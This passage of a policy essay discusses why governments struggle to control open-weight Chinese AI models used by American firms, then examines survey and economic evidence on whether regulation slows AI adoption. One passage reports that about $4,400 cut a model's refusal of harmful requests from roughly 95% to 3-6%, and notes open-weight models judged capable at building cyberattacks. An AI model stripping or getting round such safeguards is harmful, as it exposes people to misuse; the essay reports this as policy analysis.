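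Withdrawal, exclusion and terms of use all depend on a supplier that can refuse service. Once a firm has downloaded an open-weight model to run itself, it has no such supplier. A 30-billion-parameter model, stored at half a byte per parameter, takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a single high-end gaming graphics card.

American companies already use Chinese models for the kind of work that governments can't see. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a joint report on three of these companies (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each costing at least $5,000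 to run. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on a Moonshot model, which the public learned only when an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) explains that spending figures are a poor measure of how far Chinese models have spread, since Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the developers nothing and had no commercial agreement with them. Download counts don't measure use well either. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository over a year, according to the report covered in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), but one downloaded copy can serve millions of requests or none. Companies also modify and rename the files. Qwen alone had more than 100,000 derivatives by March 2026, according to Luong's *Two Loops* (2026).

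The chairmen learned about the three companies by demanding documents and briefings from them. That worked, but it took seven months.

Open weights weaken each lever in a different way:

- **Withdrawal.** Alibaba can stop publishing new versions of Qwen but can't switch off Airbnb's copy. Anthropic found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could reproduce what Fable had done in the Amazon report. By September 2026, an American developer judged a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu comparable at building cyberattacks to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.
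- **Exclusion.** A ban would stop lawful hosting and new downloads from large sites, while existing copies kept working.
- **Terms of use.** A licence can forbid a purpose, but the developer never sees the requests. Safeguards inside the model don't last either. The House report describes how an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut the share of harmful requests that Zhipu's model refused from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

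Governments would still have some power over firms that run models on rented computers. Airbnb runs Qwen with a service provider in the United States, and the US government could forbid large cloud companies to host Qwen. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. A ban on Chinese models would therefore disrupt some automation only temporarily, because the companies would switch to American models that do the same work.

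The chairmen propose rules for buyers instead. These would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, and would introduce an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. Rules for buyers can target a single industry or use, which an order to a model developer rarely can. But they would rely on companies to declare which models they run, and a company might be unable to do so correctly if its supplier had renamed a downloaded model.

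## Whether regulated industries adopt AI more slowly

In the United States, banks, hospitals and law firms seem to use AI more than shops do, even though they work under far more rules. This suggests that regulation is not what mainly slows AI adoption.

### What the Census Bureau counts as use

The Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 American businesses every two weeks. Willison (2026) traces changes to the survey's AI question in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". It now asks about "any of its business functions", which also covers marketing, bookkeeping and hiring. In October 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term, and changed the examples.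 Figures from before and after either change aren't strictly comparable.

Surveys that ask only whether a firm uses AI count a dentist who had a chatbot write one advertisement the same as an insurer that automated its claims desk. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Only about 10% of businesses responded to the surveys it used, roughly 117,000 in all, so the results could be off if firms that answer differ from firms that don't.

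### Where the industries rank

The newest figures come from different rounds of the survey. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* has the latest figures for health care and for all firms, and Poets&Quants for Undergrads has figures from a somewhat earlier round for the three leading industries. The retail figure is from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

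| Industry | Firms using AI | Survey period |
|---|---|---|
| Information, including software publishers | 43.7% | Mid-2026 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services, including law firms | 37.6% | Mid-2026 |
| Finance and insurance | 36.0% | Mid-2026 |
| Health care and social assistance | 25.3% | Late October 2026 |
| All firms | 25.0% | Late October 2026 |
| Retail | About 14% | Early May 2026 |

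AI use among all firms rose by about five percentage points between May and October, so retail's rate is probably higher now. The order was the same in early May, when 39.7% of firms in Information, 33.9% in finance, 20.2% in health care and 19.8% overall used AI.

Two of the categories are too broad to show whether regulated industries adopt AI more slowly. Professional services includes engineers, accountants and software consultants, so its adoption rate isn't specific to law firms, where AI use has also grown quickly. Health care includes nursing homes and child care.

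*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) scores large listed companies from 1 to 5 and finds technology companies ahead, followed by banks and insurers, with transport and retail slower. The Census survey leaves out railroads, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). Neither measure would show Waymo's expansion to new cities, because each counts a company once, however many driverless cars it runs.

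TechTarget reports that only 8.3% of health care firms used AI to produce goods or services in 2025, compared with 11.6% in finance and 23.2% in Information. Those figures come from the older, narrower question. By May 2026, under the broader question, the rate was 2.4 times its 2025 level in health care, 2.9 times in finance and 1.7 times in Information. Some of that is growth over time, but the larger increases in health care and finance suggest that hospitals and banks use AI mostly for work other than the services they sell. Rules that slow the regulated service but not office work could explain this, though software companies finding it easier to build AI into their products could also explain it.

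### Finance and retail

In May, AI adoption was about 20 points higher in finance than in retail. Taken at face value, a comparison that treats retail as unregulated would suggest that regulation speeds up adoption.

Hardly anybody would believe that, because the two industries differ in so much else:

- **Records.** A bank's loans and payments are already data. Much of a shop's business happens on its shelves and at its counter.
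- **Tasks.** Bank staff spend much of the day reading, writing and calculating, which language models do well. Shop staff stack, carry and serve.
- **Size.** By early October about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23% of those with one to four, and small shops bring retail's average down.
- **Payment.** An insurer that processes a claim more cheaply keeps the saving. A shop with one cashier may save nothing until it can do without the cashier.
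- **Liability.** A bank that wrongly refuses a loan can face a discrimination suit, while a shop that publishes a dull advertisement loses little. This difference should make finance slower.

The survey shows that AI adoption is about 20 points higher in finance than in retail, but it doesn't separate the effect of regulation from other differences between the industries. If finance's records, tasks and size alone would put it 30 points ahead, regulation lowers its adoption by 10 points, even though it remains far ahead of retail. If they would put it only 15 points ahead, regulation raises its adoption by 5 points. Regulation could raise adoption because a bank that has to screen every payment for sanctions has more paperwork to automate.

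Comparing health care with software fails for the same reasons, but here the mistake makes regulation seem to slow adoption a lot. AI use also varies widely within industries. Kent Applied notes that nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care. US states regulate both, so the difference probably has more to do with how much of the work is physical than with regulation.

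### Digital firms, skilled workers and paid reviews

Controlling for these differences statistically is hard with industry data, as Gan (2026) shows in *Execution and Evaluation*. Gan asked whether jobs made up mostly of "execution", such as drafting or entering data, shrank faster in industries that had adopted AI early. To remove differences between occupations, Gan compared the same occupation across 19 sectors, measuring early adoption by the share of firms in each sector that used AI in 2017.

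Between 2022 and 2025, execution-heavy jobs grew more slowly in the sectors that adopted AI early. An occupation one standard deviation heavier in execution, in a sector one standard deviation higher in AI use, grew 0.5% a year more slowly. But sectors' AI use was closely correlated with their use of cloud computing (0.92) and specialised software (0.90). When Gan included all three together, the software estimate was negative, and the AI estimate became positive and statistically insignificant.

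Gan studied employment, but a comparison of regulated and unregulated sectors would have the same problem. AI use and cloud use have a correlation of 0.92 across sectors, so only about 15% of the variation in AI use between sectors is unrelated to cloud use. With only 19 sectors, that leaves very little from which to estimate the effect of regulation.

Gan also found a correlation of 0.89 between sectors' AI use in 2017 and in 2025–26, so the industries that led before ChatGPT mostly still lead. Laws written specifically for AI can't explain much of this ranking because nearly all of them came later, but older rules, such as licensing, still could.

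Surveys of workers avoid some of these problems because they allow comparisons between people in similarly exposed jobs. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) used face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, mostly from the first half of 2024. It found that 12% used generative AI at work, ranging from under 3% to about 25% by country. Workers were more likely to use it in occupations whose tasks AI can help with, and this link was stronger for people who had degrees, did abstract work or had a say in workplace decisions. It was also stronger in countries where more workers used computers and received training.

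The result on employee say is some evidence against the idea that worker influence mainly slows AI down, though it doesn't measure the legal powers of works councils. It is also only a correlation, and firms that listen to their staff may be better managed in general. Regulation is not among the main predictors Henseke reports, so the study can show that other factors matter but not that rules are unimportant. Its data also predate most AI agents.

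In health care, payment and regulation are hard to separate even in principle. Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik (2026), in *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care*, model doctors who are paid for each report they write and who influence the rules on AI. Their gain from AI is

s = B − θx

where B is what they save because AI helps them, x is the number of paid reports that AI takes over, and θ is their profit on each report.

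Suppose a radiologist earns $50 per report, and AI that prepares the images saves $25 per scan. Over 100 scans, the radiologist gains $2,500 and supports the technology. If the AI then becomes good enough to write some reports alone, the radiologist loses $50 for each one. Once it writes more than 50 of the 100, the radiologist is worse off than without AI and has a reason to oppose it, even if the practice keeps all the savings.

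If doctors influence only how widely insurers cover AI, the model predicts too little adoption, and patients lose more value on the marginal case as the AI improves. If doctors also influence how often a person must review the AI's work, they accept wider adoption in return for paid reviews that patients wouldn't choose to buy. A rule requiring human involvement can therefore speed up adoption while making it more expensive.

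The paper contains no adoption data and makes no claims about motives, but its model fits one episode. In 2020 American radiologists' professional bodies told the FDA that they supported AI that assists radiologists but opposed AI that reads scans without a physician's confirmation. They argued that such systems might perform unevenly between hospitals, and they may also have been right. The model suggests a way to test whether lost income or concern about performance explains their opposition, since doctors on a salary, as in Danish public hospitals, lose no fee when software reads a scan. If salaried doctors object as strongly as American radiologists do, income probably isn't the reason.

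The Census survey couldn't detect this, because a practice that uses AI to measure tumours but excludes software that writes whole reports would still report using AI.

Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, looked for deeper use by matching about 888,000 public files of instructions people had written for AI agents to the tasks of 748 occupations. In occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, the match was closer where pay was higher. In those that require at least a master's degree, the match was weaker where pay was higher, and technical feasibility didn't fully account for the drop. Licensing may help explain it, since many of the best-paid occupations at that level require a licence. Another possible explanation is that people in some of these occupations, such as surgeons, rarely publish files on GitHub, a site for programmers, though the pattern also appeared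 in a separate marketplace for agent instructions.

### Comparing US states

A cleaner test would compare the same job in states that license it and states that don't. Minnesota licenses dental assistants and Wisconsin doesn't, so a researcher could check whether dental offices in Wisconsin have handed more of the assistants' paperwork to AI than those in Minnesota. Economists have used such differences to study wages, but apparently not AI use. Public Census data can't support this comparison because they report AI use by state and by industry, but not by industry within each state. The Census Bureau's own researchers could try it, since they have the individual responses. The method wouldn't work for doctors and lawyers, because every state licenses them.

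Nonnecke (2025) compares the number of AI laws in US states with public interest in ChatGPT and concludes that legislation doesn't hinder adoption and may even encourage it. The analysis, *State-Level AI Laws May Drive Adoption of AI Tools*, was written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI regulation. The claim that laws may encourage adoption is weak, because a state with a large technology industry is likely to have both more AI laws and more people curious about ChatGPT. Curiosity also isn't the same as use by firms.

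Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* describes an experiment that Cuéllar and colleagues published in 2022. They gave randomly chosen American managers information about AI regulation and asked about their plans. Those managers were less inclined to adopt AI and more inclined to spend money on AI strategy. Because the information was assigned at random, it caused the difference. But the experiment measured stated intentions before ChatGPT, and managers who have just read about a law may think about it far more than they would when choosing software on an ordinary day.

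### How fast AI is spreading

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly even if governments repealed their rules, because learning and reorganisation would still take time. Where mistakes are dangerous, someone has to establish that a tool is reliable, which takes time however capable the tool is. Rinehart made a similar case to Congress, comparing AI with electricity and tractors. On this view, safety rules partly require precautions that a sensible hospital would take anyway.

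Surveys suggest that AI has so far had little effect on employment in most firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of firms used AI, the executives' own use averaged 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found job cuts due to AI in only 2% of firms. Both surveys mostly cover the period before agents could do a day's work on their own, so they are weaker evidence about the next three years than about the last three.

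Others expect cheaper, more capable AI to overcome these limits. Firms need to reorganise less for an agent that can use their existing software, and cheaper models make smaller tasks worth automating. Better models also make fewer mistakes, which weakens the safety objection. Once some insurers settle claims at a fraction of the old cost, the rest have to follow or lose customers. People can also adopt AI on their own, as millions already do when they ask chatbots about their health.

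Growth in AI use supports this side. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI has spread among working-age Americans faster than the internet did. Henseke cites surveys in which the share of American workers using generative AI on the job rose from 26% in late 2024 to 43% in early 2026. Firms also seem to be adopting AI faster than they planned. Between December and May, 20% to 23% of them expected to be using it within six months, and by early October 24.6% were. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of firms in a sample from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, paid for AI in September, but Ramp's customers are probably keener on new software than most firms.

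The speed of adoption matters even if AI ends up doing the same amount of work. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy that can retrain only so many displaced workers at once, with adoption following an S-shaped curve. If adoption takes 14.6 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its final level, 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force for good. If it takes 4.4 years, 26% do, because the queue for retraining gets longer and more people give up. The faster path would need to raise labour productivity by at least 7.2% to make up for this. A rule that only delayed automation could therefore be worthwhile if it gave workers enough time to retrain.

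The Census figures allow a rough guess at the current pace. The share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. If adoption followed the same kind of curve and every firm eventually adopted, going from 10% to 90% of eventual adopters would take about nine years. If only half of firms ever adopted, it would take a little over six. Both estimates fall between Levy Yeyati's two cases, but they count every firm that uses AI, however little. Displacement could be much slower than adoption if most firms use AI for only a few tasks, or faster if the large firms that already have it use it to do whole jobs.
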